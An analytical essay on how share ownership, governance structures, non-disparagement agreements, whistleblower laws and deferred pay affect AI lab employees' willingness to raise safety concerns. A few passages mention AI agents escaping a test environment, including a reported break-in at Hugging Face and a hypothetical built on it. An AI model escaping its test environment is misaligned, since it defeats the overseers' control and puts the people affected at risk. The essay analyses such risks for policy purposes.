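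The economists suggest that managers used the options to discourage staff from speaking out. The first result could have an innocent explanation, because a company that exaggerates its profits looks successful and may hire more people and pay them more generously. The second is harder to explain innocently, though companies may have granted more options where staff were already loyal. The study is the closest available evidence on ordinary employees, but it concerns false accounts rather than safety. Exposing a false profit figure almost inevitably lowers the share price. A researcher who reports an alarming test result to her manager may only delay a release by a week, so her shares discourage her less from raising concerns inside the company than from raising them in public.

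A researcher who reports a problem may also cost her teammates a good deal of money. At the mean stake, a report that took 1% off Anthropic's value would cost a team of ten $4.4 million in total. *Shared Capitalism at Work* (Kruse, Freeman and Blasi, 2010) drew on surveys of more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies that paid staff partly in shares or profits. Workers with a larger stake tended to report more loyalty and were more willing to confront a colleague who was not doing her share of the work.

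Such loyalty could lead staff at a lab to pressure a careless engineer because a mistake would hurt them all, or a cautious one because she was delaying the release. The surveys covered ordinary workplaces, where most people agree on what slacking looks like, but people at an AI lab often disagree about whether another month of tests is diligence or obstruction.

According to Fore, Anthropic asks job candidates about a scenario in which its stock falls to zero because it decides to abandon its AI ambitions for safety reasons. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum for employees, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy". Amodei's reported worry about money displacing the mission probably helps to explain why Anthropic asks this.

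The question is a good one, but an interview is a poor place to ask it because candidates can guess which answer the company wants, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching. Even sincere candidates may change their minds later, because those who have no shares yet are predicting what they will want when they own $10 million worth.

### Why shareholding staff may still want caution

One employee has very little effect on the share price. The mean stake is about 0.003% of Anthropic, which is worth $1.5 trillion, so an engineer whose extra effort made the company $1 million more valuable would gain about $29. Her financial interest in supporting a release depends on how much she can affect whether it happens. If her support makes the release one percentage point more likely, that support is worth $8,800 to her, though most staff have less influence than that. For the head of a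 testing team whose report decides whether the release goes ahead, support is worth the full $880,000.

The effect of shares may therefore be concentrated in a few senior people, who are also likely to have joined early and to hold the most shares. However, Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies did better after granting options broadly to ordinary staff, mainly if they had fewer employees and more room to grow. Staff who each own very little may still influence one another.

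Employees also stand to lose a larger share of their wealth in a disaster than most investors do. A pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic and a thousand other companies would lose little if Anthropic collapsed, but an employee with $44 million in Anthropic shares and $1 million in other savings would lose almost all her wealth. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, her break-even probability falls from about 2% to 0.5%. If staff and outside shareholders advised Anthropic's board purely on the basis of their own financial interests, staff would urge more caution.

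Shareholders lose money from disasters. BP's shares fell by about half in the two months after its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. But BP's managers owned shares before the explosion, and that did not prevent it.

Most safety disputes are also about when to release, and a delay costs shareholders much less than a cancellation. Suppose another month of testing loses a tenth of the gain in the example, or 0.2% of the company's value. An employee with the mean holding would lose $88,000. If the tests reduce the chance of ruin from 0.5% to 0.1%, they save her $176,000 on average, so she should want the company to wait. This reasoning applies less to someone who plans to sell next month than to someone who intends to hold their shares for years.

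Anthropic, where nearly everyone is a shareholder, has accepted some delay. EconoTimes reported that the company had disclosed that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month. But those safeguards also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, so shareholders had an obvious reason to want them.

Some researchers own shares in more than one lab. If a pause lowers Anthropic's value by 2% and raises OpenAI's by 1%, someone with $10 million in each loses $100,000 instead of $200,000. Such people have less reason to care which lab wins. They would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down and both valuations fell.

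More than a thousand employees of frontier labs, many of them rich on paper, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in favour of tools to slow AI development. This is the best evidence that owning shares does not determine employees' views. Their position is not entirely against their interests, because a slowdown that binds every lab would hurt their own lab less than pausing alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic takes the same position in its filing and will not slow the frontier on its own. Still, employees who wanted only a higher share price had no need to sign the letter.

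These arguments make it doubtful that most staff deliberately trade safety for money. They are weaker evidence against motivated belief, since a person can sign a letter about the industry's future and still judge this week's test results too leniently. A study could test for this at Anthropic, where the valuation rose so fast that two people hired for the same job six months apart may hold equity worth very different amounts. If both groups judged the same anonymised test results, and the group with more valuable equity consistently saw less danger, that would be better evidence of motivated belief than anything from banks or brokerages. The groups would also differ a little in experience, but an outside evaluator could allow for that.

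### Shares as votes

Shares can also carry votes, and Anthropic has separated voting rights from financial rights to an unusual degree. In its registration statement, the company describes five classes of share, three of which carry no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Up to 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
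| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

An employee who turns her options into ordinary shares gets Class A votes, but the founders can outvote all other Class A holders combined. General votes choose only three of the seven directors, which limits how much the founders' voting power matters for safety. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects the other four through separate rights it has held since February. Neither the founders nor investors who want faster growth can therefore fill the board by themselves.

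Ordinary shares could become decisive if the founders disagreed. When most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. Staff would then have a real say in electing three directors. Their share of the votes would also be larger than their share of the company's value, because Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the stock, have no general vote. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

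The trustees have no shares, and Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, so the $880,000 in the example is no incentive for them. But listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock, so a disinterested trust can still elect directors who have an interest in the share price. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

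The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In October 2026 one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, says that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have had the deciding vote if the two sides had disagreed over a release.

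### When staff votes could protect or override a safety decision

Employees' Class E shares have a narrower purpose, which Popular AI describes as a vote on "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Fortune reported that before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust's role, but loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust's unpublished agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, employees now hold part of a power that used to worry people because profit-seeking investors might use it.

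If the trust's four directors voted to hold back a model that the other three wanted to release, the founders could not remove the four with their 50.1%. They could ask employees, who might be losing money with every month of delay, to join them in overruling the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with a popular chief executive against the board. In a similar vote at Anthropic, employees could override a safety decision.

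In the opposite case, the founders want to weaken the trust because it keeps blocking releases. If they need employees' consent, staff can vote no. That would protect the trust without anyone resigning or losing unvested shares, so staff would risk much less than under the pledge to resign described earlier. Fewer of them would also need to be brave, at least if the ballot is secret.

Shares should influence such a vote less than they influence a manager's decision. An employee with the mean stake has $880,000 at issue, but if she thinks her vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, voting for caution costs her $880 on average. She can afford to vote for what she thinks is right, though her shares and her colleagues' beliefs may still affect what she thinks is right.

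The result of a staff vote would also depend on who votes and how votes are weighted. Most of Anthropic's employees are recent recruits, so they would have control if each employee had one vote, while weighting votes by equity would favour early hires. Employees who resign in protest presumably lose their vote, which is another way individual departures can leave a lab less cautious.

Staff have no vote on particular releases, and even the board's role in them is uncertain. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's directors make such decisions. Staff votes can affect who oversees the company, but executives may release a model long before the votes are counted.

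OpenAI's arrangement gives a safety body more explicit power over releases. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the non-profit foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain, because it owns 26% of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to block a release.

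## Exit agreements, silence and whistleblower protection

A researcher who has no vote on a release can still resign and tell people why. In the resignation model, her explanation raises L, the lab's loss from each departure. Suppose losing her work costs the lab $10 million, and her public criticism costs it another $5 million by deterring recruits and customers. Offsetting a $500 million gain from an early release then takes 34 resignations instead of 50. If she leaves without explaining why, managers can tell her colleagues that she wanted a change, and the directors or regulators who might have stepped in may never learn what worried her.

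Silence also misleads outsiders. If ten researchers leave a lab and four of them think it is reckless, a contract that forbids criticism means the public hears no warnings instead of four, and may conclude that nobody was worried.

Two kinds of agreement limit what former staff can say. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise an employer, and it covers opinions as well as facts that are already public. A lab does not need one to protect secrets, such as code and unpublished test results, because a confidentiality agreement already does that.

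### OpenAI's exit papers

Before May 2024, staff who left OpenAI received a general release, a document in which a person gives up legal claims against a company. It included a non-disparagement promise. Willison, a software developer, quotes Kelsey Piper of Vox, who first reported that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that it existed.

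OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign exit agreements by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. Under its separation letter, they had to sign within 60 days or lose their vested units. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

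The researcher in the earlier example, with $600,000 vested and $600,000 unvested, could have lost all $1.2 million instead of only the unvested half by leaving OpenAI and refusing to sign. Many companies pay departing staff extra for a promise of silence, but OpenAI asked for that promise in exchange for letting staff keep equity they had already earned.

The company could also prevent former employees from selling vested units. After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI warned him in new papers that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Without a tender offer, he might have had to wait years to sell.

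The founding documents of the company that held staff equity also gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could join a tender offer, and let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. A researcher who angered managers could in principle be dismissed and lose equity she had earned years earlier.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left the company in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Kokotajlo has said the equity was about 85% of his family's wealth. People who had signed could not confirm that the agreement existed, so his refusal helped bring it to light. Few people would take that risk, and under such a contract the public hears only from those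 who do.

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Within days, Vox published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing these terms. The founding documents Altman signed were dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, though the provision went back to 2019.

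A signature does not prove that Altman had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. Some former staff did not believe him. Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was not a neutral witness, since he had by then moved to Anthropic and made the statement in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The threat worked on most people without OpenAI ever carrying it out, which matters more for safety than what Altman knew.

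OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from that spring, estimated that the terms had silenced hundreds of people and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to warrant canaries, which are statements some companies publish to say they have received no secret government demands for data, and delete if one arrives. Similarly, former staff who were free to talk could say so, and readers could infer that those who stayed silent might still be bound.

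In the same post, one former employee says that after OpenAI released him from his promise not to criticise the company, he still thought he could not mention that the promise had existed. He spoke only after writing to the personnel department for permission.

### Anthropic's own clauses

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and now thought using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

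Someone who rejected Anthropic's severance terms lost only the severance pay, so keeping the right to speak cost her much less than it cost Kokotajlo. But McCandlish's promise not to enforce old agreements covered people who wanted to raise safety concerns, and it was unclear whether they could criticise anything else. A researcher might reasonably wonder whether a complaint about the chief executive's honesty counted as a safety concern.

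Anthropic adopted a firmer rule in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that any non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The freedom to disclose the clause prevents the confusion that kept the former OpenAI employee quiet.

### "A Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which supports the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

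The letter made four requests of AI companies. First, they should stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using vested equity to punish critics. Second, they should create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Third, they should support a culture in which current and former staff may raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets. Fourth, they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after every other channel has failed.

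A month later the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up any whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

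The complaint relied on a 2011 SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards. But the rule protects only contact with the SEC, which has no authority over the safety of AI models.

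### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses AI risks directly. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly passed that threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. By July, METR (2026) listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that the new frontier AI laws govern.

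All employees in California may report a breach of SB 53 to the authorities or to a manager. The law makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so any engineer with reasonable cause to believe that the lab skipped a test its framework requires can report it. However, the company writes the framework, and a vaguer one leaves employees with less to report. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause, so its staff could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach.

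A smaller group, the "covered employees", may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. They are the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it to mean only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

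The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk, which in the definitions that FindLaw reproduces means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. So does a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents.

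A covered employee can take a warning to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal channel. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires them to update the person who made the report every month and to inform directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. The channel may not keep people anonymous in practice. If only six people have seen a test result, managers can probably guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid managers from trying to identify that person.

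The strongest part of the law is its rule on proof. A dismissed researcher need only show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her when the employer gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal, as employers commonly do. She can also ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge must consider how her treatment might frighten her colleagues.

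The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because if a court counted lost equity as damages, the researcher in the earlier example could claim the forfeited $7.5 million.

### Federal, New York and Illinois law

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 organisations wrote to the responsible committee in support of the bill. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill tracker on wtfvote.us, showed no progress after the Senate sent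 the bill to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger because it also covers contractors. By mid-October the defence bill had passed the House but had only cleared committee in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

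Other routes look slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. But the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even when the conduct is lawful. LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person is enough. The law helps researchers in the labs' New York offices, but not the larger number in San Francisco.

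Illinois has passed a law closer to SB 53. Its whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One provision forbids retaliation against people who disclose a breach of the law in good faith, but does not specify a recipient for the disclosure. METR thinks it may therefore protect someone who goes to the press.

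### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office began enforcing the act on the same day. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says contractors and suppliers can use the channel as well as employees, but the directive protects only people whose contracts come under EU law. Blueprint for Free Speech warns in *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that a researcher in California can send the office a report, but the office can't protect her from her employer.

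The directive also lets people go public in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It covers only breaches of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring an alarming test result could well be a breach.

Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. The Act also voids contract terms that would stop them from reporting it. On paper, a DeepMind researcher in London who worries about a lawful but dangerous release is better protected than one in California who does not work on safety.

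### Anthropic under securities law

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its staff a protection that employees of Alphabet and Meta already had. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against people who report suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. A person who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win back her job and receive back pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides double back pay for people who reported to the SEC, and it created the SEC's whistleblower awards.

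These laws protect investors, so they cover safety only when a company misleads its shareholders about it. Suppose a lab tells investors that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, while its own tests show 80%. A researcher who reports the difference probably has a case, because investors might have valued the company differently had they known the real figure. If the lab had published the 80% figure and released the model anyway, she would have nothing to report under securities law. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about human extinction, and the franker such warnings are, the harder it is to argue that a company misled investors about the danger.

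| Law | Warnings about lawful dangers | Contractors | Warnings to the press or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only, and only from covered employees | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Mainly breaches of EU law | Yes | In limited circumstances |
| British law | Yes, for dangers to health or safety | Many of them | In limited circumstances |
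| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Some of them | No |
| Proposed federal AI law | Yes | In the defence bill version | No |

### Who remains unprotected

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows gaps in whistleblower protection. In a hypothetical case, three people in San Francisco notice beforehand that the agents can escape their test environment. The first works on OpenAI's safety team, so SB 53 covers her, but only if she reasonably believes that an escape could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. She may expect something much smaller, such as a few stolen files.

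The second maintains the computers that run the tests. Unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly, he has to identify a breach of the law or of OpenAI's own framework to be protected. The third is a contractor whom OpenAI hired to attack the system to find its weaknesses. She may have understood the danger best, but SB 53 does not protect her. LawAI notes that frontier labs often use contractors for this kind of work.

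Outside evaluators are in a similar position. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that legislators cut protection for them at the last minute. The law also doesn't protect staff who talk to evaluators, because evaluators are not on its list of permitted recipients. This gap has mattered more since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, two of whom said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety organisations.

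Legal protection also does little about the financial reasons for silence. Retaliation law can compensate a researcher for losing her job, but not for a fall in the value of her shares caused by her warning. In the accounting study described earlier, companies that gave their staff more stock options faced fewer whistleblowers, even though many of those staff had some legal protection.

### What the labs promise, and the case for secrecy

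The labs' own policies could fill some of these gaps, but outsiders have had trouble comparing them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and also set up an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's scaling policy describes an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches and restricts non-disparagement clauses. Alphabet and Meta publish codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but they wrote these codes for their whole corporations, mostly with ordinary misconduct in mind.

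The labs also differ in what they have promised the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to METR's summary, signatories committed to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against those who report severe risks to the authorities. Meta did not sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

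None of these policies gives staff a general right to publish what they know, and labs have a serious argument for that. A test report on biological weapons could help someone build one, and details of a security flaw could help a thief steal the model. Leaked training methods may shorten a cautious lab's lead over competitors. Joshua Achiam, who worked on safety at OpenAI, objected to the "Right to Warn" letter partly for this reason. He thought its last request would let safety staff reveal secrets on their own judgement, and that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Managers who expect leaks may well share less with the safety staff who most need the information.

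This is a good argument against unrestricted publication. It does not justify OpenAI's old exit terms, which forbade even criticism that revealed no secrets, or a rule against telling a regulator. American trade secret law already lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Extending that immunity to reports of serious but lawful dangers would not expose any secrets to the public.

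Labs may also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing facts. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he has an interest in the subject, but the sequence of events supports him. That September, Greg Brockman had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives a researcher no claim in court if her employer dismisses her for helping an evaluator.

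Regulators also need the power to act on the warnings they receive. LawAI found that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger in confidence and keep her job, but the lab could still release the model.

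## Deferred pay, clawbacks and safety bonuses

An executive who sells her shares before a release goes wrong keeps the profit. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, some bank executives and traders collected bonuses on deals that later ruined their employers. A company can reduce this problem by keeping part of people's pay at risk for years. The evidence on such schemes comes mostly from banking and oil drilling.

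| Design | What triggers a loss | Who judges | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral with malus | Misconduct, poor risk management or heavy losses | Usually the company's board | Pay she has not yet received |
| Clawback | The same, discovered later | The board, then a court if she refuses | Pay she already has |
| Holding period after leaving | A fall in the share price | The stock market | Part of the value of her shares |
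| Debt-like pay | The company's failure | A bankruptcy court | Some or all of a promised sum |
| Safety bonus | A missed target or a poor review | The board or outside reviewers | Part of one year's bonus |

### How British banks hold back bonuses

Malus cancels deferred pay before the employee receives it, while clawback recovers pay she already has. Malus is much easier to carry out, because the company just keeps the money. With clawback, the employee may have already spent the money or paid tax on it, and the company may have to sue to get it back. California also limits employers' ability to take back wages they have already paid, so a lab there would probably prefer malus.

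Since 2010, British regulators have made large banks defer part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could endanger the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2015) announced stricter rules to discourage short-term risk-taking. From 2016, the minimum deferral period rose from three years to five for many senior staff and seven for the most senior. Banks could also claw back bonuses for seven to ten years.

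The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) loosened these rules and set a minimum deferral period of four years for everyone they cover. Suppose a top manager receives a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, her bank had to hold back £600,000 and could pay it in five yearly instalments, starting in the third year. The bank now has to hold back only £468,000 and can start paying after one year. After her third-year payment, she has £117,000 still at risk, compared with £480,000 under the old rules.

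The regulators' own analysis suggests that this is a large concession. In recent years, about 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half did within three. So the manager has already collected three quarters of her deferred bonus while most problems are still hidden. The regulators accepted this risk partly to help British banks compete for staff. They also pointed to other safeguards. For example, they expect banks to freeze a person's deferred pay while investigating her.

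The bank decides, under the regulators' supervision, whether to cancel anyone's pay. This can be awkward, since the directors who judge an executive may have approved the plan that went wrong. Banks must now also consider cutting the pay of more senior managers. Some asked how to do this when the link between a manager and a bad outcome was unclear, but the regulators declined to give further guidance.

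### When compulsory deferral backfires

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, doubt that requiring firms to defer bonuses automatically makes managers more careful. Shareholders write the contracts, and if they wanted a risky strategy before the rule, they still want it afterwards. They can respond by changing the size of the bonus or by paying more salary.

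In their model, a bank manager chooses how much care, a, to take over risk. More care makes the bank less likely to fail in later years, but nobody can observe it directly. Survival is the only evidence, and it becomes more convincing with time. If she receives her bonus only when the bank survives until date t, she takes care up to the point where

B × I(t) = c′(a)

B is the present value of the deferred bonus to the manager, I(t) measures how much survival until t reveals about her care, and c′(a) is her marginal cost of care. Shareholders can therefore obtain more care by offering a more valuable bonus or by waiting longer to pay it. Waiting is expensive because the manager is more impatient than they are and wants a larger sum in return.

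When competitors' offers determine the total value of an employee's pay package, shareholders who want her to take more care have to defer her pay for longer. A rule that requires slightly more deferral than they would have chosen then makes contracts that encourage less care more expensive, but doesn't affect those that encourage more care, so shareholders choose more care. This case seems to fit AI labs, where competing offers strongly influence senior employees' pay.

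Deferring bonuses for a very long time leads shareholders to settle for less care, whatever the competition for staff. More care requires a bigger bonus, so a long delay adds the most dollars to the cost of the most careful contracts. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant risk of failure and no pressure from outside offers, the formulas imply that deferring the bonus for twice as long as shareholders would choose raises the cost of any given level of care by about 36%.

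In the model, adding clawback to the bonus achieves nothing, because shareholders who have to defer the bonus already make it depend on the bank's survival. Where competition for managers is strong, shareholders also turn some of the bonus into salary, which the bank cannot take back. Clawback helps only if it also covers salary and the manager has good outside offers.

Hoffmann and colleagues find that deferring pay can achieve the best available result on its own only when shareholders' interests are fairly close to society's. At an AI lab, limited liability can make those interests diverge widely. Deferring pay for a few years might correct a modest bias towards early release, but the model gives little reason to expect more.

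### What the rules did to bankers' pay and risk-taking

The 2016 change in Britain lengthened the deferral period for some bankers but not others, so the two groups could be compared. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) followed 778 material risk takers from 2014 to 2017. Total pay rose by 8.9% in 2016 for those whose deferral period became longer, compared with 6.8% for the rest. Banks had also been deferring more of some bonuses than the law required. They cut this voluntary part from 4.7% to 2.2% of the bonus for the affected group, and from 4.5% to 3.5% for the others.

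These results suggest that banks paid bankers extra for waiting, which offset part of the rule's effect. But the affected bankers were more senior, and Britain introduced a separate regime of personal accountability for top managers in the same year, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. A two-point difference in pay growth is also a small cost if deferral makes people noticeably more careful.

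Banks found it easier to get around the cap on bonuses, which Britain applied from 2014 until 2023. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when a banker's bonus came close to the maximum of twice her fixed pay, her fixed pay grew by about 5% more over the next year than that of similar colleagues, while her total pay did not grow noticeably more slowly. The cap therefore moved money into fixed pay, which a bank could not defer or cancel as it could a bonus.

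There is less evidence on whether banks became safer. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the pay code that Britain introduced in 2010. Systemic risk, the danger that one company's trouble spreads through the financial system, afterwards rose less at British banks than at other British companies. This is encouraging, although regulators were tightening other banking rules in the same years. More bank chief executives also left voluntarily, which suggests that some would rather leave than accept such terms.

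Sakalauskaite and Harris also cite a laboratory experiment in which malus reduced excessive risk-taking. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) is more sceptical, arguing that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions to be either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk. That is a demanding standard, since a rule could help without being either. Malus probably makes people somewhat more careful, but nobody knows by how much.

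### Shares that executives must keep after leaving

A company can also let an executive's shares vest normally but forbid her to sell some of them until years after she leaves. Britain's corporate governance code has recommended since 2018 that listed companies have a policy on this, and large investors commonly expect a two-year holding period.

Barring executives from selling their shares until two years after they leave makes it harder for them to profit from a short-lived rise in the share price. The studies of vesting described earlier found that chief executives cut investment shortly before they could sell. Under this rule, an executive no longer controls the company's decisions when the sale approaches. Suppose she leaves a lab with $30 million of shares, and it emerges a year later that thieves copied a model she had failed to protect. If the shares fall by 20%, she loses $6 million.

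An employee who resigns keeps shares that are under a long holding period, unlike unvested shares, so the holding period does not increase the pay she forfeits by leaving. It also doesn't require a committee to decide whether she was to blame for any harm. But harm lowers the share price only if it costs the company money, and a costly delay can lower the price even if it is good for everyone else. A holding period also discourages public criticism, as a lock-up does, so it suits the few people who approve releases better than the many who might need to warn about them.

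### Pay that loses value when the company fails

Some pay works like a loan to the employer. A company might promise an executive $1 million a year in retirement with no separate fund to secure it. If the company does well, she gets no more than that, but if it goes bankrupt, she has to claim the money alongside the other creditors.

Edmans and Liu argued in *Inside Debt* (2011) that executives should hold their company's debt alongside its shares. A bonus for avoiding bankruptcy gives a manager no reason to limit the damage once bankruptcy is certain. A manager to whom the company owes money still has a reason, because the amount she recovers depends on how much the failed company is worth.

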